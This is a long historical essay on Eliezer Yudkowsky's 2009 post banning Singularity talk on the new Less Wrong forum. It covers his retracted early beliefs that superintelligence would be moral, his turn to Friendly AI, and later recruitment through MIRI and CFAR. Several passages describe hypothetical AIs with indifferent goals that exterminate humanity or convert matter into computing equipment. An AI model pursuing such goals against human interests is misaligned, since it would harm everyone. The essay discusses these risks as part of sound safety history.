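# Yudkowsky's "...And Say No More Of It" (2009) and his early mistakes about the Singularity

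## What Yudkowsky had believed about the Singularity and given up by 2009

"...And Say No More Of It" is a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality, published on 9 February 2009. In it, he announced that Less Wrong, the discussion forum he was about to open, would ban talk of the Singularity for two months. By "Singularity" he meant the point at which smarter-than-human minds come into existence and transform the future. He had by then spent twelve years on the subject, and had already told his readers that he had been badly wrong about it for roughly the first six.

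The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about the systematic mistakes people make. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were its main writers until early 2009. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Overcoming Bias*, the blog usually covered topics ranging from cognitive psychology to probability theory, and occasionally artificial intelligence.

Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he co-founded in July 2000 that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first aim was to bring about the Singularity. A year before the founding, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) had listed the technologies and resources he thought this would take and proposed an institution to do the work. The institute later worked on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for both a superhuman AI built so that its goals reliably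 preserve what humans value and the research problem of building one. The danger he came to see depends on what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, uses the added ability to improve itself further, and so becomes more capable very quickly.

His retractions come from twelve blog posts he wrote in September and October 2008 and later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). He wrote them quickly, and the archive GreaterWrong (2008) dates three of them to consecutive days, 17 to 19 September. In the posts he refers to his younger selves in the third person with a year attached, such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001", who argue different things. The later book edition of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) replaces "the Singularity" with "the intelligence explosion" in some places.

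### How he came to the idea

Yudkowsky grew up favoring technology. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that the book left him with a picture of scientists and engineers on one side and fearful regulators on the other. He learned of the Singularity in 1996 and, as he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, knew at once that he would spend his life creating it.

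In an email of 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky put the Singularity at about 2025 (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). He had turned seventeen two months earlier, according to the birth date in Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and was writing to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He argued that computers double in power every eighteen months, and that the brain performs about 10^17 operations a second while the machines of the day managed 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years. Computers would then do the research, and each doubling would also double the speed at which they think. The next doubling would take eighteen months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, so that after three years in total computing power "goes to infinity". In the same email he called these arguments "actually totally implausible",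 but also said that human history would end in under thirty years. He has since written that the Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the regularity behind those doublings.

Yudkowsky's belief that greater intelligence had to bring greater morality mattered more than the date. His parents had always told him that experience and maturity counted for more than intelligence, and he had concluded that people who said this did not understand intelligence. When somebody asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought of his own ethics, which he had worked out by thinking hard, and of how one would explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. In that spirit, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

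In 1997 or 1998, while arguing with fellow enthusiasts who thought molecular nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, Yudkowsky first realized that a technology could wipe out the human species. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, so instead of slowing down he kept his existing plan to hurry, now for a different reason.

### The 1997 argument

Yudkowsky wanted to show that building a clever machine was right whatever morality turned out to be, rather than rely on a hunch that such machines would be good. His argument, as he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, uses expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, you multiply the value of its outcome in each possible world by the probability of that world, then add up the results.

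Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so no act is better than any other, and the case drops out of the sum. One may therefore act as if life has a meaning without knowing what it is. People have argued about that for millennia and got nowhere, so the problem is probably too hard for humans, and the sensible course is to build a mind that can solve it. Yudkowsky gave no figures. With invented ones, the calculation looks like this:

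| | Probability | Build a superintelligence | Do not build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life has a meaning | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Life has no meaning | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 10 | 2 |

Building comes out ahead by 8, and it would still come out ahead if the probability in the first row dropped to one in a thousand, because the second row adds nothing to either column. The argument also included a reply to people who feared for human survival. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, then either that is the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do, in which case nobody can object to building it.

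The first flaw he names is in the use of zero. If both cells of the second row held 100 instead, the totals would be 90 and 82, and building would still come out ahead by 8. The row cancels because its two entries are equal, whatever their size, so a world in which everything is equally and hugely meaningful affects the decision no more than one in which nothing matters. Utilities only record how an agent ranks and weighs outcomes against one another, so adding the same constant to all of them changes no decision. The younger Yudkowsky had treated utility as a substance that the universe contains more or less of, with a "meaningless" universe containing none.

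The other flaw is more serious and is in the first row, where building scores 50 because the superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. Yudkowsky had thought of "should" as a force that would compel any mind to do whatever it worked out it should do. He had equated what people mean by "right" with what an argument could compel every possible mind to do, and had not noticed that this was an assumption. Without that assumption, there is another possibility that the table leaves out. It could be that no argument moves every mind, that a superintelligence is not motivated by anything humans value, and that killing everyone is still wrong.

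How did someone who prided himself on finding flaws miss these? Partly he was too good at refuting other people, and he never turned the same severity on his own position. He also had a principled excuse for vagueness. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* he recalls refusing to define "intelligence" because he had watched AI researchers define it as something small, such as logical deduction, build that, and declare victory. The worry was fair, but it let him rest a plan for the whole species on words he could not explain. (He counts the refusal among his best mistakes too, since it sent him off to read neuroanatomy and cognitive psychology for years.)

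Yudkowsky had answered the old objection that no "ought" follows from facts alone by arguing that, by the same reasoning, nothing could exist, since every real thing seems to need another real thing to come from. He then saw morality, existence and consciousness as three linked mysteries, all beyond human concepts and probably requiring new physics. He recalls in another post on the site Read the Sequences that he expected neurologists to find that neurons exploit quantum gravity, as the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested.

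### From Bostrom's objection to a fallback plan

Yudkowsky wrote down the 1997 argument from memory eleven years later, and he warns that he does not trust his reconstruction. Better evidence survives from December 1998, when he debated the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the mailing list of the Extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to surpass human limits. Yudkowsky (1998) quotes Bostrom as being "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans are wicked. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind might well recognise good and bad but would not necessarily be motivated to act on that knowledge. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions before launch as time allowed.

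Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if the designers got the values wrong, an AI with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom. Errors in the starting values would either cancel out or compound, he thought, and nobody could know which. So he wanted to program the AI to look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set. He gave a 1 percent chance that coercing an AI would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also thought that making sure superintelligences would be kind to humans would be immoral, on a level with torturing children to death.

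In this reply, Yudkowsky warns that a slightly wrong specification of human values could produce something horrible, which is close to what he later taught. But he had no reason to expect an AI without built-in values to do better, and he nearly admits this when he writes that he hopes and prays its course will converge on the right answers. Bostrom had distinguished knowing what is good from wanting it, which Yudkowsky had treated as the same in his 1997 argument. Yudkowsky took four more years to accept the distinction.

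In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky writes that he began to change his mind in 2000 because of a small worry about fairness. He believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, so nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over the project. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. If people in a meaningless world still want to live, and building a superintelligence gets them killed, the entries in the second row of the table are no longer equal. If the entry under "build" becomes –100 and the one under "do not build" stays at 0, the totals become –70 and 2.

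Yudkowsky could easily have said that nothing obliges anyone to respect preferences in a meaningless world. He didn't, because Brian Atkins, who provided the start-up money for the Singularity Institute, would presumably prefer not to die even if the world was meaningless, and Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to have cause to regret helping him out of altruism. So he began to work out a fallback morality to write into an AI in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic. He now thinks his reasons hardly mattered. The work forced him, for the first time, to think about morality as something a programmer would have to specify.

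The fallback grew into a near-book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute launched on 15 June 2001. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans (Yudkowsky, 2001). It already set a demanding standard. A solution could not depend on the AI staying limited in intelligence or believing falsehoods, since such safeguards fail in the long run, and a perfect Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well means. The document also mentioned an AI that exterminates humanity while turning the solar system into computing equipment to settle a mathematical conjecture. But Yudkowsky attributed this scenario to an imaginary sceptic and suggested that an AI which fully understood human judgement might avoid the problem.

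Yudkowsky recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that Friendly AI was a contingency plan for what he still called the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. Having a fallback let him doubt the 1997 argument by degrees, 10 percent and then 20, without feeling that the world would end if he was wrong. But because his doubt grew gradually, no single moment forced him to rethink the plan. Until 2000 he had wanted any superintelligence at all, as fast as possible, by every method at once, in an open-source version of the Manhattan Project. He dropped the open-source project but was still in a hurry, and the institute still meant to start writing code as soon as it had enough money.

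### The optimization process and the full stop

The break came in 2002, as Yudkowsky describes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). He was drafting a paper on how general intelligence is organised, which contrasted blind natural selection with human thought that looks ahead. An acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, read the draft and asked whether his picture of AI followed the human mind too closely. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to understand, an answer he now regards as an excuse.

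Then he tried to write a science fiction story involving a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and so forced the earlier events leading up to it. Like natural selection and human intelligence, this plot device narrowed the future to a small part of what was possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

That abstraction overturned six years of belief because it replaced his picture of a mind that could reflect on its goals, grow wiser, and realise that its makers had meant something else. The new picture had only two working parts: a model linking possible actions to their outcomes, and a utility function ranking the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would pursue different outcomes with equal skill, and nothing in it favours what is right. He looked again at the AI he had designed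 in 1997 and saw that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". As far as the design was coherent at all, the AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools: computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. One might expect roughly this from a system designed to gather means for a purpose it never finds.

A commenter called Roko objected that some minds, including his own, are not optimization processes of this kind, and that a simple mathematical description of an agent is no reason to build one. Yudkowsky granted that humans are poor optimizers but kept the insight. His retraction of the 1997 plan can still stand, because it required only that a powerful optimizer indifferent to humans be possible, and Roko had not denied that.

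*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes what Yudkowsky did next. In late 2002 he decided to say that he was not ready to write code. This put him at a disadvantage, he explains, because people in the field respected a working program, or at least a promise to start one once funding arrived, and had no recognised place for someone who intended to build a general AI, could not yet do so, and was trying to find out what was missing. One reader replied that the place does exist and is ordinarily called theoretical AI research. Yudkowsky refused to flatter himself that he had almost destroyed the world. He also refused to take comfort in never having had any code to run, since he had fully intended to write some.

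Yudkowsky had earlier considered the risk of making a fundamental mistake and argued that it was worth taking. He writes that he had never felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me", no matter how good his reasons were or how far ahead of his rivals he was. He then adopted the rule of going no further until he positively knew it was safe.

### Debts, and an unreliable memory

Besides Atkins's money and Gilliam's criticism, Yudkowsky credits a handful of books and people. He had come across the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who documented regular errors in human judgement, but had put off reading their collected research because it was not available online. Gilliam found this annoying and bought him the book. Yudkowsky writes in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that it taught him that the scientific good manners he had learned from the physicist Richard Feynman were not enough.

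The larger influence was E. T. Jaynes, the physicist who wrote *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. Yudkowsky already reasoned in the Bayesian way, which means updating probabilities by asking how likely each hypothesis made the evidence. In his example, a mathematician mentions that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. The chance that both are boys is one half if a mother of a boy and a girl would have been equally likely to mention the girl, not the one third that comes from counting the remaining combinations. Jaynes convinced him that these rules are laws rather than handy tools, so that every departure from them does some harm. Yudkowsky wanted to master his own subject as Jaynes had mastered his. He called "a full stop", threw out his old theories and took up probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to minds that modify themselves. He took the wording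 of his new standard, to do only what one can do in no other way, from a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin. He also learned from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning that precision saves time.

Two friends helped Yudkowsky judge his own ability. In *The Level Above Mine*, he recounts lending Jaynes's book to Mike Li, who said that Jaynes came across like a thousand-year-old vampire. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and Li said no. When Yudkowsky asked Marcello Herreshoff whether he knew anyone substantially more intelligent than him, Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky took this answer into account in his plans. He reasoned that some younger reader might overtake him, and would save time if he warned about the mistakes he had made.

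Yudkowsky says in two of the posts that he remembers why things happened much better than when, and that he cannot be sure of the order of events or even the year. For example, he does not know whether he read Jaynes before or after he saw his mistake. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* who had followed the events placed most of them about a year earlier, and recalled being relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". The commenter's memory may be no better than Yudkowsky's, since the document is dated June 2001, though drafts circulated before that. The 1998 email and the 2001 document date the beginning and end of the change, but the order of events in between comes from memory.

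In February 2009 Yudkowsky told a reader that *Creating Friendly AI* was obsolete as well, and that nobody should take anything in it as his current view unless he explicitly said so. He said it had all been replaced by other posts on Overcoming Bias, a good AI textbook, or his later proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were better informed. Elsewhere he has asked people to treat whatever he wrote in 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name. But that same month in 2009 he wrote that building a new, cleanly and correctly designed AI still seemed the safest and shortest way to a good future, and that he would go back to posting about plain rationality.

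## What the post argues

By February 2009, readers of Overcoming Bias had seen months of posts about AI and the far future. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky then spent much of January writing about "Fun Theory", his name for the study of what a future worth living in would contain. After that he published a post about how easily such a future could be lost, and an eight-part story about humans meeting aliens.

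Meanwhile, Less Wrong was nearly ready. On 27 January Yudkowsky had told readers that the new forum would run on Reddit's source code and that users would vote every post up or down. He had saved a final series of posts, on building communities of rationalists, to get the forum started.

### A cause that is not the AI

Yudkowsky published "The Thing That I Protect" on Saturday 7 February, a little over a day before the post that announced the ban. In an earlier essay, "Something to Protect", he had argued that people become rational by caring about something more than they care about their current way of thinking. He had deliberately left out what he himself cared about. He told a commenter that naming it would have turned a piece on rationality into "overt propaganda".

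Now he named it. His cause is not Friendly AI, or "not anymore", and he thinks that anyone inspired mainly by the image of a perfected machine would be a dangerous person to build one. He then considers the pattern of human values, which so far exists only in human brains. If that pattern disappears, nobody will be left to steer the future towards anything worthwhile, so he has to defend it. But what moves him is the belief that humanity's future can be far better than its past, and he pictures children who grow up without knowing our world or even understanding it. He rejects any future in which people fade away on Earth while inscrutable robots carry on without them. (Ten years earlier he had thought that creating its successors might be humanity's whole purpose.)

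AI is therefore his means to the cause, and he can change how he promotes it without giving the cause up. He promised one more post on "this Singularity business". "...And Say No More Of It" went up about 29 hours later, early on 9 February UTC (Sunday afternoon in California).

### Ulterior motives and a pure heart

Yudkowsky begins with a rule: "Anything done with an ulterior motive has to be done with a pure heart." The overt purpose of his blogging was to help people think more clearly. He says openly that one of his ulterior motives was to find people who would support work on Friendly AI.

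Yudkowsky's reason for the rule is practical. His cause gains from an essay on rationality only if some readers come away thinking better. An essay that keeps turning to Friendly AI teaches less well, so it produces fewer of the people he hopes to recruit. He therefore has to treat teaching rationality, the overt purpose, as worth doing well for its own sake. A perfect reasoner might work out exactly how much propaganda to include. When a reader questioned the logic, Yudkowsky asked him to consider imperfect agents, who may get less of what they want by always pursuing it directly.

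Yudkowsky later gave similar advice about charity in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings that come from helping, and "utilons" are units of good done. He recommends getting each wherever it is cheapest, because a gift chosen for both reasons produces neither well. The comparison is limited because a donor can get the two from different places, whereas Yudkowsky's recruiting depends on his teaching.

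The rule allows a writer to mention his cause sometimes, and Yudkowsky thought he had gone well past that. He admits his reasons were selfish. The ideas had been building up painfully for years, and once he started writing about them he kept going. He apologises to uninterested readers for having "polluted" their blog.

### Years without traction

Yudkowsky writes that if the problem of Friendly AI didn't exist, he would probably have devoted more or less his entire life to human rationality. He guesses that he would have got much further. Many people already respect rationality, and he saw the New Atheists and the spread of Bayesian methods as pushing in the same direction. But he distrusts this thought, because replacing a hard problem with an easy one is a way of avoiding the hard one.

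But Yudkowsky had spent years trying to launch a Singularity movement directly, and "it just wasn't getting traction". He says that at some point you have to admit your way of doing something isn't working and try another.

His new plan is meant to lead back to the hard problem. First he would produce rationalists, meaning people who can "shut up and multiply", or follow an expected-value calculation even when the result feels wrong. Then he would try to recruit some of them. He would have to accept that the rest would go elsewhere, and care about the community whether or not anyone from it joined him.

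A few weeks later, in *Rationality*, he explained why this need not harm a cause. The essay is about the interest many causes share in clearer thinking. If campaigners for atheism and for legalising marijuana both teach their supporters to face uncomfortable truths, each campaign gains some people the other has taught, even though the two causes have little to do with each other. No campaign keeps everyone it trains, and Yudkowsky thinks trying to keep them all can backfire.

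Yudkowsky gives no membership or donation figures in the post, so readers have only his word for how bad the lack of traction was. He also doesn't discuss the possibility that people had heard the case for the Singularity and found it weak. He blames the approach instead, and offers two explanations for why it failed, one that applies to almost any research and one particular to Friendly AI.

### The lawyer in the soup kitchen

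The general explanation starts from an old puzzle about a lawyer who spends an hour volunteering at a soup kitchen. If he had spent that hour at his firm and donated the pay, the kitchen could have hired five people, so by volunteering he provides only a fifth of the soup he could have.

Yet the hour also keeps him involved, and he is more likely to donate substantial sums later. Volunteering for an hour provides four fewer hours of kitchen work than donating an hour's pay, and 48 minutes' pay would buy those four hours. On these figures, volunteering therefore provides more help if it leads him to donate more than 48 minutes' pay that he would otherwise have kept. Yudkowsky is stricter in *Money*, an essay on why serious altruists should pay specialists. He accepts the hour in the kitchen if the lawyer needs it to stay motivated, but says the lawyer should also donate some of his earnings.

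Outsiders can't spend an hour helping with research on the theory of Friendly AI, as they could at a soup kitchen, so they never form the attachment that might later lead them to donate. Yudkowsky suspected that this was why individuals rarely fund science at all, and said he should write about it.

In *Helpless Individuals*, posted on 30 March, Yudkowsky gives the example of a study of the genes that help cattle resist a parasitic disease. The work takes years and only specialists can do it. Donors are also less moved by a photograph of a scientist whose salary they pay than by one of a puppy they helped to find a home. So governments, companies and foundations set money aside for science, and scientists compete for it. Yudkowsky knew from experience how hard it is to raise money for science from individuals, but says he understood the reason only when he thought about other people's projects.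 He had wondered why Seth Roberts's readers didn't get together to test Roberts's theory of obesity.

If that is right, the Singularity Institute would have struggled to attract donors even if its subject were ordinary. The cause of human rationality does not have this problem. Its supporters could write to newspapers, hold events, start a magazine, or press schools and companies to teach common errors of judgement. Students could hand out copies of Yudkowsky's essay "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" on campus.

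### Why a bigger goal might make people care less

The same students could hand out the same flyers for the sake of Friendly AI, and here Yudkowsky thought something stranger was going on. He sets out how far a flyer is from the finished machine, which I have put in order from the flyer onwards:

1. Handing out flyers helps the project gain traction.
2. Traction brings a regular flow of money to pay specialists. Meanwhile, mathematically gifted people have to accept, at gut level, that minds are part of the natural world.
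3. The project recruits theorists from among those people.
4. The theorists work out the theory.
5. Programmers write the AI and teach it.
6. Somebody presses "Run".

Let R be the good a flyer does by making people more rational, F the value of a successful Friendly AI, and p the amount by which one flyer raises the chance of success. The flyer is then worth

R + pF

Nobody knows p, and it is surely tiny. But as long as the flyer doesn't harm the project, p is not below zero and the total is at least R. With invented numbers, if R is 10, F is 5 million and p is one in a million, the flyer is worth 15. Someone who cares about both goals should then be 50% more eager to hand it out than someone who cares only about rationality. Yudkowsky observed the opposite, as though the idea of Friendly AI "sucks the emotional energy out of its own subgoals".

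He offers two guesses at the cause. Building the AI may be so fascinating that all the preliminary work seems dull by comparison. Or people may come to treat the research as a "sacred magisterium" and then be unable to get excited about any work outside it. Someone handing out flyers purely for rationality has neither problem. The guesses suggest different remedies, though he doesn't pursue them. Nearer goals would help with the first problem, and a less exalted view of researchers would help with the second.

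A third possibility is that people judge a task against the best alternative they can think of. Suppose an hour of theory is worth 500 on the same scale. The flyer is still worth 15, but it now looks trivial. A gifted mathematician may be right to leave the flyers to others. If someone can't do the theory, the comparison doesn't change what he should do and only discourages him.

Yudkowsky came close to this explanation in *Rationality*. He recalls that the incoming president of an unnamed organization said it had had little luck telling people "This is the best thing you can do". The X-Prize Foundation had done very well by telling rich people about "a cool thing you can do". Yudkowsky thinks that calling something "best" adds little motivation, requires much more proof, and invites comparison with every other good thing a donor knows about.

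He bases all of this on his impression of the people around him and does not compare groups of volunteers. Any research is hard to fund from small donations, which could explain much of what he saw.

Yudkowsky also claims more broadly that the concept of Friendly AI "carries risks to mental health" whether or not it is true. He lists AI with quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem and consciousness as subjects that tend to drive people crazy. The loss of enthusiasm is the only risk he explains. For the others, he writes a mock line of computer code that imports the craziness of morality, metaethics, AI, noble causes and futurism, among other things. The claim is a warning from someone who knew the field well, but he describes no cases and gives no other evidence.

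### The rules and the ban

Yudkowsky's fear was that whatever had slowed the Singularity movement would spread to the new one. He wanted Friendly AI to have a place on Less Wrong, but a limited one, and he proposed the same limits for every cause:

- Members may sometimes discuss their causes, and supporters of different causes can use the forum for company and to improve their skills.
- Nobody should bring Friendly AI into a post that isn't directly about it.
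- Nobody should look for hooks to turn every loosely related conversation towards a favourite cause. Readers should vote such comments down "to oblivion".

Yudkowsky thought this much exposure was enough to recruit a fraction of the rationalists the site produced, and that any more would poison the community.

For Less Wrong's first two months, Yudkowsky wanted a simpler rule that banned all discussion of Friendly AI and anything else related to the Singularity or an intelligence explosion. He wanted to protect the new community's enthusiasm, restore the balance after his own run of posts, and stop a forum meant for a general audience from narrowing until it disappeared.

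The site's "About" page, which went up on 23 February, asked users to avoid two topics, the Singularity and artificial general intelligence, until the end of April 2009. The only reason it gave for the ban was to prevent "topic drift" while the community was getting established. The LessWrong wiki page *topic that must not be named* records the same topics and date. A later version of the "About" page omits the ban and describes the site as devoted to "refining the art of human rationality".

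### What Yudkowsky withdrew

In the post, Yudkowsky gives up the strategy of building a movement directly around the Singularity and admits that he wrote too much about the subject on a blog meant for other things. He doesn't retract any claim about AI. He still regards Friendly AI as the hard problem, wants theorists to solve it before anyone presses "Run", and hopes to recruit some of Less Wrong's readers to help. He doesn't mention the beliefs he had retracted the previous autumn.

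Yudkowsky was prepared to give up the word "Singularity". In the comments he complained that "mutant alternate versions" of the idea had captured the public's attention, and said the Singularity Institute might have to change its name, though nobody there had yet thought of a really good alternative.

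## Can a community for clear thinking also serve one cause?

Yudkowsky thought a community for clear thinking could also serve one cause, as long as its members mostly kept quiet about the cause. In the comments, a reader called Nominull replied that this was mathematically impossible, because anyone who takes a second aim into account will sometimes pick something other than what is best for the first. By this argument, a writer can't fully serve his readers' thinking while trying at all to recruit them.

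Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a blog teaches 1,000 people to think better if it never mentions its author's cause, but recruits none of them. With an occasional mention, it teaches 950 and recruits 4 percent of them, or 38. With the cause in every post, it teaches 300 and recruits 6 percent, or 18. The occasional mention loses 50 students, which is Nominull's point. But one of Yudkowsky's imperfect agents, desperate for recruits, might see the rate rise from 4 percent to 6, overlook the hundreds who have stopped reading, and end up with 18 recruits instead of 38. A rule to teach as if nothing else mattered protects him from that mistake, but only if he still obeys it when recruits are scarce.

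A later commenter wanted Less Wrong separated from the Singularity Institute altogether. The commenter didn't mind the posts about the institute, and thought of them like the banners on Wikipedia, but believed the split had to happen eventually. Another proposed inviting more causes to recruit on the site, and wondered why none had come when Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that they would be welcome. Yudkowsky's rules treated all causes alike, but the Singularity Institute's was the only one whose advocate had founded the site and written most of its core reading.

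AI attracted some readers. One who had been around for two months begged Yudkowsky to bring the topic back. Another reader thought the Singularity movement already had too much traction.

Yudkowsky wanted to recruit some of the people who came to Less Wrong to learn to think for another cause, but he was open about it, so the site wasn't bait. He said so before it opened, on the blog where its first readers already were. He repeated it on Less Wrong on 29 March, in *Rationality*, where he wrote of a "not-so-hidden agenda" and said he had turned to "creating rationalists" after years of bogging down at the institute. A milder complaint is still fair. The site's "About" page gave topic drift as the only reason for the ban, so a newcomer who read only that page would have learned nothing about recruitment.

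### Why the direct approach failed

In 2009 Yudkowsky blamed the nature of research, which gives outsiders little to do, and the strange effect of Friendly AI on people's enthusiasm. Two years later he told an interviewer that AI research "simply can't compete" with a charity for cute kittens unless the audience understands errors of judgment such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care hardly any more about a much larger problem than a smaller one. He added that the institute had been growing faster since he set out to explain the basics.

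In all these explanations, the trouble comes from the subject or the audience. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, attributed much of it to the institute, and his criticism is useful because he took the cause seriously. GiveWell (2010) had called the risks and upsides of AI enormous, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff, he told them he accepted many of their controversial premises but was still far from believing they had the right team or approach.

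Karnofsky gave his reasons the next year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He disputed the institute's theory of AI and objected that it had few impressive endorsements, no clear goals for measuring progress, and staff who seemed busier with Less Wrong and "rationality training" than with AI theory. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

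Karnofsky thought that when people rejected the institute's arguments, it tended to conclude that they reasoned badly instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. This complaint applies to the 2009 plan, in which Yudkowsky responded to a lack of traction by setting out to train a better audience. Karnofsky saw that promoting rationality might be a way of building support, but said this gave the institute all the more reason to test whether its own people were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball would not show that their writer played it well.

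Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, agreed with the criticism of its past competence. He recalled that when he phoned its advisors after his appointment, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". The people he had hoped would run it while he worked on theory and wrote his essays hadn't managed it either, and only steady funding had kept the institute going until it hired Muehlhauser. A commenter who had watched several small charities up close thought this was normal and said they often take years to turn from a "band of conspirators" into a professional organization. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) still defended the institute as an important place to donate.

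Yudkowsky didn't mention management in the 2009 post, a serious omission because poor management would produce the same symptoms as a subject that drains enthusiasm. But poor management doesn't rule out his explanations, and the theft came too late to account for the years before the post. The direct approach also had some success. Muehlhauser later wrote that many useful people had come through the writings about AI, "but not enough of them". Rich supporters came too. Of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute told Karnofsky it had raised in the past year, $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel.

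The institute's donor records from 2000 to 2009, along with interviews of people who stopped giving or never started, could help distinguish between these explanations. If people agreed with the case but drifted away because they had nothing to do, that would support Yudkowsky's explanation. If they found the arguments weak, that would support Karnofsky's, and many unanswered emails would point to poor management. The change of leadership in 2011 is a rough natural experiment because the cause stayed the same, but Less Wrong was also growing then.

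### Whether the plan worked

Users enforced the ban themselves. When somebody included a disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI in a list of unorthodox opinions, another user replied that such topics had to wait until May and that the thread should go no further. Someone else asked whether the ban covered thought experiments about Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices. Users also discussed a sister site for AI, so that a separate rationality community could continue after the ban ended. According to LessWrong's old wiki, members began referring to "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and occasionally to an institute that must not be named either.

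Muehlhauser later said that once Yudkowsky had gathered enough people who understood how complex and fragile human values are, the institute "started pushing on AI again". It's hard to say whether the two-month ban protected anything, because there was no similar community without a ban to compare Less Wrong with.

More evidence is available about recruitment, though little of it is numerical. The institute ran a fellows program that brought interesting people in for a few months, at a total cost of about $15,000 a month. Its staff told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. One person who knew the program from the inside recalled a points system that rewarded conference papers and karma, the score that users earn from votes on Less Wrong, but gave nothing for administrative work. Under that system, the institute and the forum were not kept apart, because the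 institute's program rewarded activity on the forum.

A more formal separation came with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at multi-day workshops. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute, began building it in 2012 at Yudkowsky's suggestion. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says the institute's tactics are to hold research workshops and hand "community growth stuff" to CFAR as far as possible. Muehlhauser adds that community-building and rationality training had occupied the institute for most of its history.

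CFAR's work remained tied to the cause. In the CFAR fundraising post *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon writes that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, as the institute was by then called, or because they thought it would help in some other way. The Longterm Wiki dates CFAR's announcement of a focus on AI safety to 2016, but the donations suggest that the focus began before the announcement.

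The main organization for teaching rationality relied largely on money from people who cared about AI, which casts some doubt on Yudkowsky's guess that he would have got much further by working on rationality alone.

About 1,900 people attended CFAR programs of four and a half days or more. Salamon says some went on to work at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute, another organization concerned with AI risk, though she doesn't say how many. She recalls that when she joined the field in 2008, perhaps twenty people worked on AI risk, doing the work of about five full-time staff.

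Salamon also describes how recruiting affected the teaching. Her account is the best evidence for Nominull's side because she was carrying out the plan. She found participants most worth her attention if they might do good AI safety work, donate, or spread the group's culture, and she was too tired to care much about their other skills. She thinks the alumni community narrowed in the same direction. She contrasts it with the people who commented on Overcoming Bias and went to its meetups between 2007 and 2011, who engaged broadly and deeply without forming a school of thought.

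Not everyone at CFAR was there for AI. One former instructor used to say she taught "defensive driving for your brain". This mix of aims left some outsiders unsure what the center was for, and a member of its team has since said it should have chosen a better name and described itself more clearly in its fundraising. Salamon maintains that she generally told participants about a recruiting agenda when it affected her dealings with them. The charge of covert recruitment is stronger against CFAR than against the 2009 post, although these accounts sound to me more like confusion than secrecy.

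CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025, when it announced new workshops and asked people to call it "A Center" instead of "the Center". Salamon has dropped recruitment as an aim. She doesn't know whether the center can cover its costs without recruiting, and says she would rather close it than start recruiting again. The center's accounts over the next few years should show whether enough people will pay to learn clear thinking for its own sake.

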